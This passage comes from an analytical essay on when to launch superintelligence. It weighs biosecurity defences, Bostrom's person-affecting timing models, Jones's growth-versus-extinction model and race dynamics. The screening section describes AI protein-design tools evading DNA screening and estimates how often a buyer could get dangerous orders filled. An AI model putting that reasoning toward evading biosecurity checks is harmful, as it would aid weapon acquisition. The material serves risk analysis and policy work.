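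**Screening DNA orders.** Companies that make DNA can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check the customer's identity. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that the United States made this screening mandatory on November 5, 2026 for the suppliers of federally funded researchers. Those researchers must buy synthetic DNA, and machines for making it, from approved suppliers. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days.

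The best evidence that screening works comes from tests of the screening software. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes how Wittmann and colleagues evaluated four screening systems. AI protein-design tools could produce variants of dangerous proteins that the systems did not reliably catch. After the researchers disclosed the weakness, revised methods detected substantially more of these variants. This shows that defenders can repair screening quickly but have to keep repairing it.

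The American policy has several gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT told *Science*, in an article 王 summarizes, that it covers only sequences of at least 50 base pairs, so an attacker could order shorter pieces from several suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that it doesn't apply abroad or to DNA synthesis machines already in use, and that people can alter microbes without making their DNA from scratch. Privately funded buyers are also exempt. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress could end that exemption with legislative text that already exists. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, warns of gridlock in Congress but thinks foreign suppliers may adopt screening anyway to keep their American customers.

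In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) describe the biosecurity organization Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030, which are for more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and for 90% to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen, and 90% of those catch a given dangerous order. A buyer who picks one supplier at random then succeeds 28% of the time. A buyer who can try three suppliers without anyone reporting the refusals succeeds 63% of the time, and a buyer who knows which supplier doesn't screen always succeeds. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want to keep attackers unsure which suppliers would let an order through.

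**Early detection.** If infections double every four days, detecting an outbreak four weeks sooner cuts the number of people infected when the response begins by a factor of 128. Many health agencies learned to track Covid in sewage and could build on that experience, though covering most of the world would probably take years. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) suggests that AI could help such systems spot a dangerous virus early enough to contain it. Monitoring could still miss a pathogen it isn't designed to look for, or one that spreads for months before causing symptoms. If an attacker released a pathogen in fifty cities at once, the warning might come too late to contain it.

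**Cleaner air and protective equipment.** Filters, ventilation, germ-killing ultraviolet lamps and respirators (tight-fitting masks) can protect people from airborne pathogens that nobody has identified yet. American standards require an N95 respirator to stop at least 95% of test particles, although a poor fit lets in more.

Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that dies out because buildings already filter their air and 60% of people wear masks or stay home when a test detects the virus. Suppose each infected person would normally infect four others, and clean air halves transmission. With clean air alone, each case would lead to two more. If instead 60% of people neither caught nor spread the disease, each case would lead to 1.6 more. The outbreak would grow with either measure alone, but with both, each case would lead to 0.8 more and the outbreak would shrink.

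Those figures are invented, and how well a lamp clears a test room doesn't determine how many infections it prevents in a city, where people also infect each other at home. Governments can stockpile respirators within a few years, but owners have to install air-cleaning equipment one building at a time, which could take decades. Institutions can add to the delay. Buterin notes that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid is airborne. Neither respirators nor air cleaning would do much against a disease that spreads through food, water or insects.

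**Rapid vaccines.** In 2020, companies took about eleven months to go from the published genome of the Covid virus to the first authorized mRNA vaccine. Fully vaccinating half of humanity took roughly another year. A pathogen designed to spread quickly could do most of its damage in that time. Some pathogens resist vaccines altogether, such as HIV, which still has no vaccine after four decades of research.

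These defenses can reduce existential risk without preventing a pandemic. If enough respirators reached the people who run power plants, farms and water systems, a disease could kill very many people without ending civilization. That makes protective equipment more valuable here than its effect on the number of infections would suggest. But screening and respirators that each halve the risk would together cut it to a quarter only if they failed independently, and an attacker skilled enough to evade screening may also be better at defeating the other defenses.

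Laboratory performance and Covid don't show how much these measures would lower the yearly risk of existential catastrophe. A large reduction over ten or twenty years seems plausible if governments pay for several layers of protection. Screening alone would be a weak basis for a long delay. Gronvall calls screening one tool among many and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

### Narrow AI as a substitute

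In *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre 2023, revised 2025), Anthony Aguirre, who runs the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, proposes replacing the pursuit of general AI with "tool AI". He would forbid systems that combine great capability, generality and autonomy. He thinks a system with only one of these features, such as the Go program AlphaGo, would raise few problems, while one with two would need careful management.

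The essay's chapter *Engineering the future* argues that humanity would lose surprisingly little by delaying general AI, since scientists with powerful tools could still make rapid progress in medicine and other fields. It concedes that cures would take longer and calls this a real downside. It also argues that waiting preserves the option to build general AI once people can guarantee its safety. The value of that option depends on how well the tools and other defenses limit background risk in the meantime.

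Forethought, a research organization, makes the more limited proposal of speeding up particular AI applications that reduce existential risk, without assuming that these can replace general AI. Its examples include forecasting, treaty verification and pathogen monitoring. It thinks that steps such as collecting specialized data or preparing agencies to adopt a tool can sometimes bring a key application forward by months or even years, but doubts that anyone could bring one forward by decades.

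A few months can matter if they determine whether a danger or its defense arrives first. Suppose a new laboratory technique adds two percentage points a year to background risk until a defense is ready. Having the defense six months sooner avoids about one percentage point of risk, as much as ten years of background risk at 0.1% a year.

Developing a tool faster may also speed up general AI. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) expects this effect to be very small for applications such as negotiation software. It could be larger for tools that automate research, since methods from one field may carry over to another. In the example, with a launch risk near 10%, if building the defense also brought general AI forward by a year, the lost safety research would cancel the gain.

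People's time is also limited, and Forethought suggests that around 30% of those working on existential risk should already be focusing on such tools. In the basic model, moving people from safety research to defenses improves humanity's best odds if it reduces background risk by a larger proportion than it reduces safety progress. Some of the tools Forethought recommends would automate safety research, so they could both lower background risk and speed up safety progress.

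The defensive AI available in 2026 is much more modest than either proposal. It includes the repaired screening software and SynthID Bio, which Google DeepMind built to put a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins without impairing their function. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* calls SynthID Bio a proof of concept and presents it as a way to give DNA suppliers more confidence that an order is safe. An attacker could avoid the mark by using a design tool that doesn't add one.

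Carlsmith agrees that tools weaker than superintelligence would strengthen the case for slowing down if they lowered background risk, but he expects harsher trade-offs than Aguirre hopes for. He may be right, partly because the features Aguirre would restrict are often what make a system useful. If a program designed a vaccine, people would still have to run the trials, find the factories and persuade governments to pay. A system that could do all of that would need broad knowledge and considerable freedom to act.

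Making AI narrow doesn't prevent misuse, either. The protein-design tools that got past DNA screening were narrow AI. They pose little risk of taking over the world, but they can help someone make a weapon. Aguirre points out that a person who wants chemical weapons today has to find and persuade a team of chemists, and that a strong AI tool could replace that team. He therefore wants strict limits on which systems developers may release to the public, because users can usually remove the safeguards from a published model.

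His answer to whether institutions can manage such tools is "a clear…maybe", and he thinks they are likely to succeed only while the tools stay about as capable as the best systems of early 2025. AI has since advanced far beyond that. In a 2026 interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Why we should build AI tools not AI replacements*, he again calls for limits on access, along with legal liability and safeguards outside the models.

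Replacing general AI with narrow AI can lower launch risk while raising background risk. Suppose narrow tools cut the yearly risk from pandemics by 0.03 percentage points through better vaccines but add 0.05 points by helping attackers. The yearly risk during the delay rises by 0.02 points, and the best length for the delay is therefore shorter. Whether the tools reduce risk on balance could depend on who is allowed to use them.

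### Would a slowdown delay the defenses too?

Defensive tools rely on many of the same chips, models and researchers as general AI, so how a slowdown affects these tools depends on what it restricts.

In *d/acc*, Buterin describes an emergency power to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop unless international bodies approved them every week, and each approval would cover all of them or none. This would keep the authorities from favoring one company, but they also couldn't exempt a vaccine laboratory. Defenders would have to rely on consumer hardware, which the plan does not restrict, or on work they had finished before the cut.

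Aguirre's limits would interfere less. He would cap the computing power behind the largest systems, and he expects companies to focus on improving and specializing smaller ones. Defensive tools might then arrive sooner because more engineers would be working on them. Carlsmith also wants restraints on AI to leave room for benign uses, partly because he thinks governments are more likely to adopt restraints that do.

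Even so, a freeze on general models would hold back some defenses. Forethought expects broad AI progress to make many of its applications possible, so better data and preparation can't fully replace stronger models. In the first table, one defense would halve background risk. If a slowdown delays it from year 5 to year 10, humanity's best chance falls from 93.0% to 91.9%, which removes nearly all the defense's benefit.

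The defenses that depend least on advanced AI are therefore the safest to count on during a slowdown. Governments can stockpile respirators, improve ventilation and extend the screening of DNA orders to every buyer without a new AI model or a large share of the world's chips. They can also begin before anyone agrees to a pause.

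## Whose losses from waiting count

Respirators and cleaner air could make a long delay safer for humanity, but they would do little for an 85-year-old who hopes superintelligence will cure old age and who will probably die of ordinary causes before the delay ends. Two people who agree on background risk, launch risk and safety progress can therefore still want launch dates decades apart, if one counts individual deaths as a loss from waiting and the other counts only the end of humanity.

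### Launching now or never

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts individual deaths. He first compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. Without superintelligence, he assumes people now alive have 40 years left on average, which is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth (73) minus its median age (a little over 30). With it, he assumes medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, so people would live another 1,400 years on average.

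If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, people can expect (1 − x) × 1,400 more years. That is more than 40 years as long as

x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

Unless AI has more than a 97% chance of killing everyone, launching it today gives people now alive a longer life expectancy than never launching it.

The threshold is this high only because the assumed gain is so large. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 33%. The average also doesn't show who gets the extra years. On LessWrong, an online forum where Bostrom posted the paper, one commenter imagines that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires get the treatment. Average life expectancy would then rise by about four hours, and hardly any risk would be worth taking. If a tenth of humanity got the treatment, the threshold would still be 77%, although the other nine-tenths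 would face the risk without gaining any extra years.

Another commenter says the model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 97% of people, with the remaining 3% living for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second outcome monstrous. Bostrom replied that it would be highly misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable". He meant only that developing AI would raise life expectancy at any risk up to that level, and his later models include considerations that this one leaves out. He also thinks there may be moral reasons to treat killing people by lottery differently from letting technology advance.

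The 97% threshold doesn't help decide when to launch. At a launch risk of 50%, launching today is far better for people now alive than never launching, but launching in nine years is better still.

### The best date for people now alive

Bostrom's next model allows people to wait while research makes the launch safer. He sets m₀, the yearly risk of death before the launch, at 1/40 (2.5%) and m₁, the risk afterward, at 1/1,400. If the launch comes in year t, a person can expect to live

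(1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p(t)) / m₁

more years. The first term is the time a person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow.

Suppose people wait one more year. Research lowers launch risk by r × p, and each unit of risk removed is worth 1/m₁ years of life. A fraction m₀ of people die during the wait and lose the (1 − p)/m₁ years they could have expected after a launch. Everyone also gets a year of ordinary life. Multiplying all three by m₁ shows that waiting pays as long as

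r × p + m₁ > m₀ × (1 − p)

This is the basic model's condition with the ordinary death rate in place of background risk, plus a small term for the extra year of ordinary life. Setting the two sides equal gives

break-even launch risk = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

and the time launch risk takes to fall to that level is

best wait = (1/r) × ln(p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁))

Suppose each year of research removes 10% of the remaining launch risk, so that r is 0.105. The break-even launch risk is then 18.6%. The best wait is about eight months if launch risk starts at 20%, and 9.4 years if it starts at 50%.

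These results barely depend on the exact figure of 1,400 years. If people could live forever after a successful launch, the second wait would shrink only from 9.4 years to 9.1. But if superintelligence added just 20 years to the average life, the best waits would be about 11 years and 20 years. The case for hurrying therefore depends on radical life extension.

The death rate matters much more, and Bostrom's is too high for the near future. He counts 170,000 deaths a day, or about 0.76% of the world's population a year, less than a third of the 2.5% in his model. A constant 2.5% produces the right average lifespan only by letting too many people die early and too many live past 100. With a death rate of 0.76%, the best wait rises from eight months to about 11 years in one case, and from nine years to 20 in another. The true figures would be somewhat lower, since the people now alive will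 die at a faster rate as they age. Even so, with a more realistic death rate, some of the cases where Bostrom would launch immediately become waits of around a decade, even if future generations are given no weight.

### The best date for humanity

If only humanity's survival counts and the background risk is 0.1% a year, the basic model gives a best wait of about 38 years for the case with a 50% launch risk, four times as long as Bostrom's. For a 20% launch risk, it gives 29 years instead of eight months.

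In Bostrom's model, a launch risk of 18.6% is acceptable for people now alive, but for humanity as a whole the launch should wait until the risk falls to 0.9%. The thresholds differ because a year of delay carries a 0.1% chance of human extinction, while 2.5% of the people who hoped to benefit from the launch die of ordinary causes in that year.

Choosing either date over the other involves a serious loss. Launching after 38 years instead of nine raises humanity's chance of surviving from 81% to 95%. But at Bostrom's death rate, only 39% of the people now alive would live to see the launch, instead of 79%, and their average life expectancy would fall from about 910 years to 565.

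Binder describes the same conflict in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. He warns that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, because selfish actors who value their own survival should take riskier gambles than humanity should. Suppose a new technique cuts launch risk from 50% to 18%. In Bostrom's model, a company run by people who care only about their own lifespans would wait nine years without the technique but launch at once with it. Because the company no longer waits, humanity's chance of survival rises only from about 81% to 82%.

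Better medicine would bring the two dates closer together. Bostrom suggests that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years without general AI, they might favor launching in 50 years, because most of them could still expect to be alive. In his formula, cutting the yearly risk of death by 90% lengthens the best wait at a 50% launch risk from 9 years to 32. A critic on LessWrong complains that the paper never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, even though it could greatly change the answer. Bostrom replied, without giving numbers, that progress in longevity medicine has been slow but AI short of general AI might speed it up. He agrees that if people could become safe both individually and collectively, the person-affecting view would favor a much slower pace.

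### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom was far more patient in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, where he took the impersonal view and argued that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of 10 million years would lose less than 1% of the time in which people could settle and enjoy them, while one percentage point of existential risk means an expected loss of 1% of that whole future.

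Bostrom still cites the paper as showing that very long delays can, in theory, be best from the impersonal view. But the trade works only if the delay itself is safe. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, waiting uses up the percentage point in about ten years. (If launch risk is around 50%, background risk counts only half, so it takes about twenty.)

A delay of 10 million years would add less than one percentage point of risk only if background risk were below about one in a billion per year. Ord's estimate for natural hazards alone is a thousand times higher. On the impersonal view, therefore, the lost time is almost irrelevant, but background risk matters even more, which limits the wait to decades in the examples above.

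### Discounting, risk aversion and the worse off

Bostrom also tests what happens when people don't value every year of life equally. In this table, each of the three middle rows adds an assumption to the row above it. In every row, research removes 10% of the remaining launch risk each year.

| What people count | Best wait if launch risk is 20% | Best wait if launch risk is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life for people now alive | 8 months | 9.4 years |
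| The same, with later years discounted by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| The same, with life twice as good after the launch | Launch now | 6.7 years |
| The same, with mild risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |
| Only humanity's survival, with a background risk of 0.1% a year | 29 years | 38 years |

**Discounting** means caring less about a year of life the further off it is. At 3% a year, 1,400 years are worth about 33 years to someone today, and 40 years are worth about 18. A successful launch that extends life from 40 years to 1,400 then makes it less than twice as valuable, instead of 35 times as valuable, so people have less reason to gamble on a launch.

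If life is much better after the launch, a higher discount rate can shorten the best wait instead of lengthening it, because impatient people want the better life sooner. For example, if life after the launch is twice as good and the launch risk is 50%, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the best wait from 7.7 years to 5.7.

A better future can justify hurrying only up to a point. At a 3% discount rate and 10% safety progress, people should wait whenever launch risk is above about 34%, even if life afterward would be infinitely good. A better future makes reaching it more important, and above that level of risk, research raises the chance of reaching it by more than delay lowers it.

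**Risk aversion** lengthens the wait. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, even though their expected years of life are the same either way. Bostrom models this by valuing each extra year of life slightly less than the one before. With the strongest risk aversion he considers, the waits in the fourth row become 1.9 and 9 years.

**Priority to the worse off** generally shortens the optimal wait. Someone who is old, sick or poor has less to lose from a failed launch and may not live to see a later one. If we apply Bostrom's formula to individuals and assume a launch risk of 50%, someone who expects to live ten more years should want to wait only about four months, while someone who expects to live sixty should want to wait almost 13 years. Giving extra weight to the first person's interests therefore favors an earlier launch. Bostrom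 points out that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average, even though their populations are younger, so giving them priority also favors launching earlier.

The argument depends on what makes someone badly off. On one view, which Bostrom calls the "full cup", a person who has reached about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more years. The young would then have the most to lose, and it would be best to wait significantly longer. Bostrom rejects this view, arguing that old age now seems less worth having mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or older would give up at most one month of a year of life for excellent health.

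None of these adjustments moves the date as far as switching to the last row does.

### Economic growth against extinction

The economist Chad Jones considers the question in terms of income. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), he asks how long society should run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. Houlden (2024) explains the model in an Effective Altruism Forum post with nearly the same title and extends it to pauses.

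Suppose AI raises consumption by a fraction g each year and has a yearly chance δ of killing everyone. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

g > δ × v

Surveys suggest that Americans value a year of life at about six times average yearly consumption. If AI brings 10% growth at a 1% yearly existential risk, the gain is 10% and the loss is 6%, so society should switch it on. As in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, extra consumption matters less to people as they get richer, so this ratio rises. Society should switch the AI off when the ratio reaches 10, because the loss would then equal the gain.

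How long society should run the AI depends again on γ, the measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, society should run the AI for 40 years and accept a 33% chance of extinction. If γ is 2, it should stop after about four and a half years, with a risk of about 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, it should never switch the AI on at either value of γ.

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more than higher incomes do. Suppose AI halves the yearly risk of death from 1% to 0.5%, and people discount their own future by 1% a year. A life is then worth 67 discounted years instead of 50, so people should accept up to a 25% risk of extinction in exchange for the lower death rate, even if extra consumption is worth almost nothing to them. This benefit doesn't shrink as people get richer, because the model measures the lives AI saves in the same units as the lives it puts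 at risk. Jones and Bostrom therefore agree that longer lives are what justify accepting a high risk, though Bostrom assumes a far larger gain in lifespan.

Jones's simplest model leaves out economic growth without AI and the possibility of making the AI safer first, both of which weaken the case for running a dangerous AI. When Houlden adds ordinary growth of 2% a year, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15 in one case, and to zero in some others.

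Houlden then considers a six-month pause before switching on an AI that would bring 30% growth at a 1% yearly risk. The pause lowers that risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. In most of the cases Houlden tries, the pause makes people worse off, by up to about 0.4%, because they have to wait for the growth. It helps only if extra consumption keeps much of its value and either people discount the future very little or the pause lowers the risk to 0.9%. In the best case, it raises the value of the future by 3.27%.

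Houlden also looks for the best length of pause when each year of waiting cuts the yearly risk by 10% or 20%. The best pauses include one of 5 years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.6%, and one of 13 years, which lowers it to 0.27%. A note from August 2025 acknowledges an error in Houlden's original table of these results. With the corrected code, some pauses are worthwhile after all. A lower discount rate makes the best pause much longer. This fits Jones's basic model, where a 1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes has the same effect as a 1% discount rate.

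These results are a poor guide to actual dates, and Houlden warns against taking them literally. But they show that someone can give weight to future generations and still oppose a short pause, if they discount the future by several percent a year and expect the pause to achieve little.

### Future people, children and consent

Critics of Bostrom's 2026 paper mostly accept his arithmetic but reject his choice of what to count. The person-affecting view has some intuitive support. *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* points out that if we decline to create a person who would have had a good life, nobody who exists is worse off. But it also notes that future lives could contain everything that makes our own valuable, such as joy, knowledge and love.

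On LessWrong, Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, compares Bostrom's analysis to advice for someone who doesn't want to die and doesn't mind killing other people to avoid it. He argues that if earlier generations had followed the same reasoning, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. He also thinks almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if everyone now alive still had a happy life.

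Bostrom answers that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, or "a caucus in a 'moral parliament'". He thinks philosophers can learn something by working out one part at a time. He adds that governments behave more as if they wanted to benefit their present citizens than every possible future person equally. Habryka accepts this but replies that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

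Habryka seems right about that, and a small change to the model makes a large difference. Another commenter reran Bostrom's calculation for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With a launch risk of 20%, the best wait rises from eight months to 11 years, and people still expect to live about 1,000 years. Waiting becomes better in every case where immediate launch was best in Bostrom's original table. By the same method, the wait at a 50% launch risk rises from nine years to about 20. So the person-affecting results hold only for people who care little or not at all about anyone born later.

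A second criticism is that the model misses much of what people now alive want. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, points out that people want their children to have happy lives, the world not to end, and to live in a world they understand. A person-affecting view could count all of these wishes, but a model that adds up years of life leaves them out. Haggstrom makes a similar objection. He expects that most ordinary people would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a life of 1,000 years.

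Bostrom had considered concern for family. Grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but younger people may want an earlier one for their parents' sake, and he thinks the two might roughly cancel out. That conclusion seems hasty for parents of young children. A launch that kills everyone would take almost all of a child's life, while a grandparent who dies during a delay loses the hope of extra centuries but has already had a long life. Whether the two concerns cancel out depends on how people compare those losses, which is what Bostrom and his critics disagree about. He concedes that accounting for people's wish that the world not end would require the analysis he set aside, of which launch dates minimize existential risk.

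Kulveit also objects that the patient has no say in the surgery comparison, which is close to Haggstrom's demand for the consent of most of the world's population. Bostrom replies that a patient can make the final decision and still benefit from an analysis of the options. He doesn't expect the date to be set by ideal or fully legitimate processes, so he thinks it more useful to ask how people might nudge them. This defends doing the analysis but doesn't answer the demand for consent. If most people would refuse the gamble, a calculation that it would lengthen their lives doesn't give anyone the right to take it for them.

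Haggstrom and Habryka also object to how the paper presents its conclusions. Habryka objects that it flatly calls surgery "the appropriate analogy", although the same paragraph opens by saying the analysis takes a person-affecting view. Haggstrom fears that policymakers will take the results as advice, while Bostrom can say he was only exploring one point of view. Bostrom concedes on LessWrong that people may well quote the paper carelessly, and the paper warns that its analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

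Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, defends the person-affecting case and would go further than Bostrom. He argues that delaying AI would gravely harm billions of people, including his readers' own parents, by delaying medical progress. He refuses to take seriously a view that gives real weight to each of the more than 10²³ people who might one day live, because it would make the interests of everyone alive today negligible. Others who share his conclusion cite behavior such as falling birth rates, government borrowing that later generations will have to pay back, and political debate that is almost entirely about people who already exist.

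This is a strong objection to the view that present people hardly count, but few of the critics hold that view. Someone can care mostly about the living and somewhat about the future, as in the rerun of Bostrom's model, and still want to wait a decade. People's behavior is also weak evidence here, because those who have few children or vote for lower taxes aren't choosing to risk everyone's extinction.

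Barnett admits that his case for speeding up depends largely on launch risk being low. If that risk is low enough, it hardly matters whose losses count. Suppose launch risk is 1%, research removes 10% of it each year, and background risk is 0.1% a year. The best launch date would then be immediately for people now alive and in about seven months for humanity. At a launch risk of 20%, the two dates would be 28 years apart.

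## How real slowdowns change the comparison

In the models, a single decision-maker chooses a launch date for everyone and keeps to it, but nobody has that power in reality. A real slowdown would depend on companies that compete for customers and governments that distrust each other, so it could go wrong in ways that the formula for the best waiting time leaves out.

These failures change different numbers in the model. A slowdown can raise launch risk if work moves to less careful developers, or if chips and algorithms pile up and make later progress abrupt. It can raise background risk if enforcement brings great powers closer to war. It can also be too short or too long. The table shows some of these effects in the standard case, where launch risk starts at 10%, research cuts it by 10% a year, and background risk is 0.1% a year.

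| What happens | Chance of coming through |
|---|---|
| Humanity launches today | 90% |
| Humanity pauses for 23 years, as planned | 96.7% |
| The pause collapses after 5 years | 93.5% |
| The pause collapses after 5 years, and a build-up of chips has doubled launch risk | 87.4% |
| Only careful developers pause, and a rival launches after 5 years at a 20% risk | 79.6% |
| Enforcing the 23-year pause doubles background risk | 94.5% |
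| The pause lasts 100 years | 90.5% |

If the pause collapses early, humanity is still better off than if it had never paused, because researchers have had five more years. The pause does harm only if it also makes the launch more dangerous. In this example, a build-up of chips would have to raise launch risk by more than about 57% to outweigh the benefit of those five years.

### Why separate actors launch early

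With a background risk of 0.1% a year, the break-even launch risk for humanity as a whole is about 1% in the standard case. A government that fears nuclear attack might face a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction, even in fairly peaceful times. Considering only its own interests, it should launch once the launch risk falls to about 9%.

In the standard case, that government launches after one year instead of 23, and humanity's chance of survival is about 91% instead of 96.7%. The government accepts the same estimate of launch risk as everyone else but has more to gain from early protection, so it doesn't have to be reckless or mistaken about AI to launch early. If several governments could launch, the one that felt most threatened would set the date for all of them.

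Warning such a government about AI would therefore not be enough. Reducing the other dangers it faces could help more. If arms control cut the threat to the government from 1% a year to 0.3%, it would wait about 12 years before building general AI.

### Two countries and a stag hunt

In Carlsmith's example, two countries could each build superintelligence. One of them believes the risk of extinction is 50% if it builds it first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. People often call this kind of race a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* does. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by rushing, whatever the other does, so both rush even though both would prefer that neither did.

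Carlsmith agrees that a country has a strong reason to rush if its rival is rushing. Building general AI first lowers the risk of extinction from 60% to 50% and lets the country shape the world that follows. But if the rival holds back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, and the extra power may not be worth that. If it isn't, the situation is closer to a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will. Going slowly together and rushing together are both stable outcomes.

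Which game the countries are playing depends on how bad each thinks it would be to lose. Suppose a country values extinction at 0, a world led by itself at 1, and a world led by its rival at v. If neither rushes, it expects something halfway between the two worlds. When the rival waits, rushing is worth 0.5 and waiting is worth

0.9 × (1 + v) / 2

Waiting is better if v is above one-ninth. Below that, the country would rush even if it knew its rival would wait, and the race really is a prisoner's dilemma. Leaders who see a rival's victory as hardly better than extinction therefore can't rely on the version of the game in which each side would wait if it knew the other would.

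Even in a stag hunt, waiting makes sense for a country only if it is confident enough that its rival will wait too. If v is 0.5, and each side has an even chance of winning when both rush, the country must think there is at least a 46% chance of that. Inspections can raise that confidence without changing what either side wants. Carlsmith warns that assuming the other side will cheat can be self-fulfilling.

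Real races could be easier or harder to slow down than this. If two rushed projects can fail independently, a second one adds to the danger, and holding back may be best whatever the rival does. But a government that doesn't believe in the danger may rush regardless, and wouldn't want an agreement to slow down.

In August 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving went further, arguing that it is no longer rational for anyone at a leading laboratory to work on making AI more capable, because the danger is so high and each person or company that stops makes it easier for others to stop. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes Irving's comment in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, wasn't ready to agree, but was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier.

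### Work moving to less careful developers

A company that slows down alone can do so safely only while its lead lasts. If it is six months ahead, it can spend six months on safety without falling behind, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". After that, it has to speed up or drop out of the race. If it drops out, it can move more of its staff to safety research that everyone can use, but the remaining developers still pose the danger.

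National laws can hold back every company in a country at once, which is why Carlsmith is more hopeful about them than about treaties. But these laws don't bind foreign rivals, so democracies that adopt them could lose their lead to authoritarian states. Carlsmith thinks people worried about AI safety have been too slow to admit this. If an authoritarian state used superintelligence to make its rule permanent, that would also be an existential catastrophe, so launch risk should include the chance of this.

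It is uncertain how much work would move abroad. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project argues that Chinese progress largely depends on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Axios reports that American laboratories and policymakers have the opposite fear, as they see Chinese models with downloadable weights catching up with American ones.

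Both could be right over different periods. A follower that copies the leader can close the gap even while its own progress slows. Suppose China would need a year to catch up if American development halted. The United States would still be ahead after a pause of a few months, but if it paused alone for five years, China could lead for the last four.

### Chips and algorithms that pile up

A pause can also make much faster AI progress possible once it ends. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* examines this danger in the AI Futures Project's plan, which would pause most progress in AI software from about 2030 while companies kept building data centers. More computing power lets developers use safer designs, such as large models that reason in readable text. But it would also speed up an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better versions of themselves.

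In the plan, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal broke down in 2033, the explosion would be 25 times faster than without the plan, and if it broke down in 2040, about 600 times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks in 2033 or a day in 2040, leaving people almost no time to correct mistakes.

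Unused algorithms would also accumulate. The plan lets companies research new methods if they publish them, and an international body decides which are too dangerous to use. Anyone who broke the deal could adopt all the banned methods at once. Forethought points out that this also makes the pause less stable, because a government that fears a secret project elsewhere has a reason to start its own first.

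How much harm this does depends on what would have happened otherwise. If an intelligence explosion already had a 99% chance of killing everyone, making it faster could hardly lower humanity's chances. The harm is much greater if a shortage of computing power would have prevented any explosion and launch risk would have been only 10%. So people who are optimistic about AI should worry about the build-up more than pessimists should. But the speeds are extrapolations, and nobody knows how much launch risk rises when an explosion is 25 times faster.

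The AI Futures Project answers that a broken deal should return the world roughly to where it started. American data centers would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and their chips would need regular coded permission from China to keep running. Chinese data centers would be in Canada under the same arrangement with the United States. Each side could destroy the other's computing power if it caught the other cheating.

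Forethought doubts that either country would destroy the other's data centers to punish cheating. Fear of retaliation deters nuclear attacks, but here it would also deter the victim from punishing the cheat, because the victim's own data centers would be destroyed in return. Both countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then could be most of the economy. This seems to be Forethought's most serious objection, since better inspections would not remove it. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the attack without human approval. That might make the threat believable, but an error in detecting cheating could then start a war.

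The alternative is to stop building chips and let software improve slowly. Forethought leans toward starting this way because governments could later allow more chips if needed, but few would agree to demolish data centers they had already built. The drawback is that secret projects can steal or copy software much more easily than chips.

Better algorithms could also undermine a pause that limits only computing power. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with 10% of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half. If the requirement halves every five months, the fast end of the estimate, these times fall to about 1.4 and 2.8 years.

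Safety research might slow during a pause because researchers need computing power for experiments, or it might speed up with help from AI. Carlsmith expects limits on chips to hold back dangerous AI for at least a few years, and he considers those years the most valuable for safety research. In the standard case, the first five years of a 23-year wait provide about half of its benefit.

### Enforcement and the risk of war

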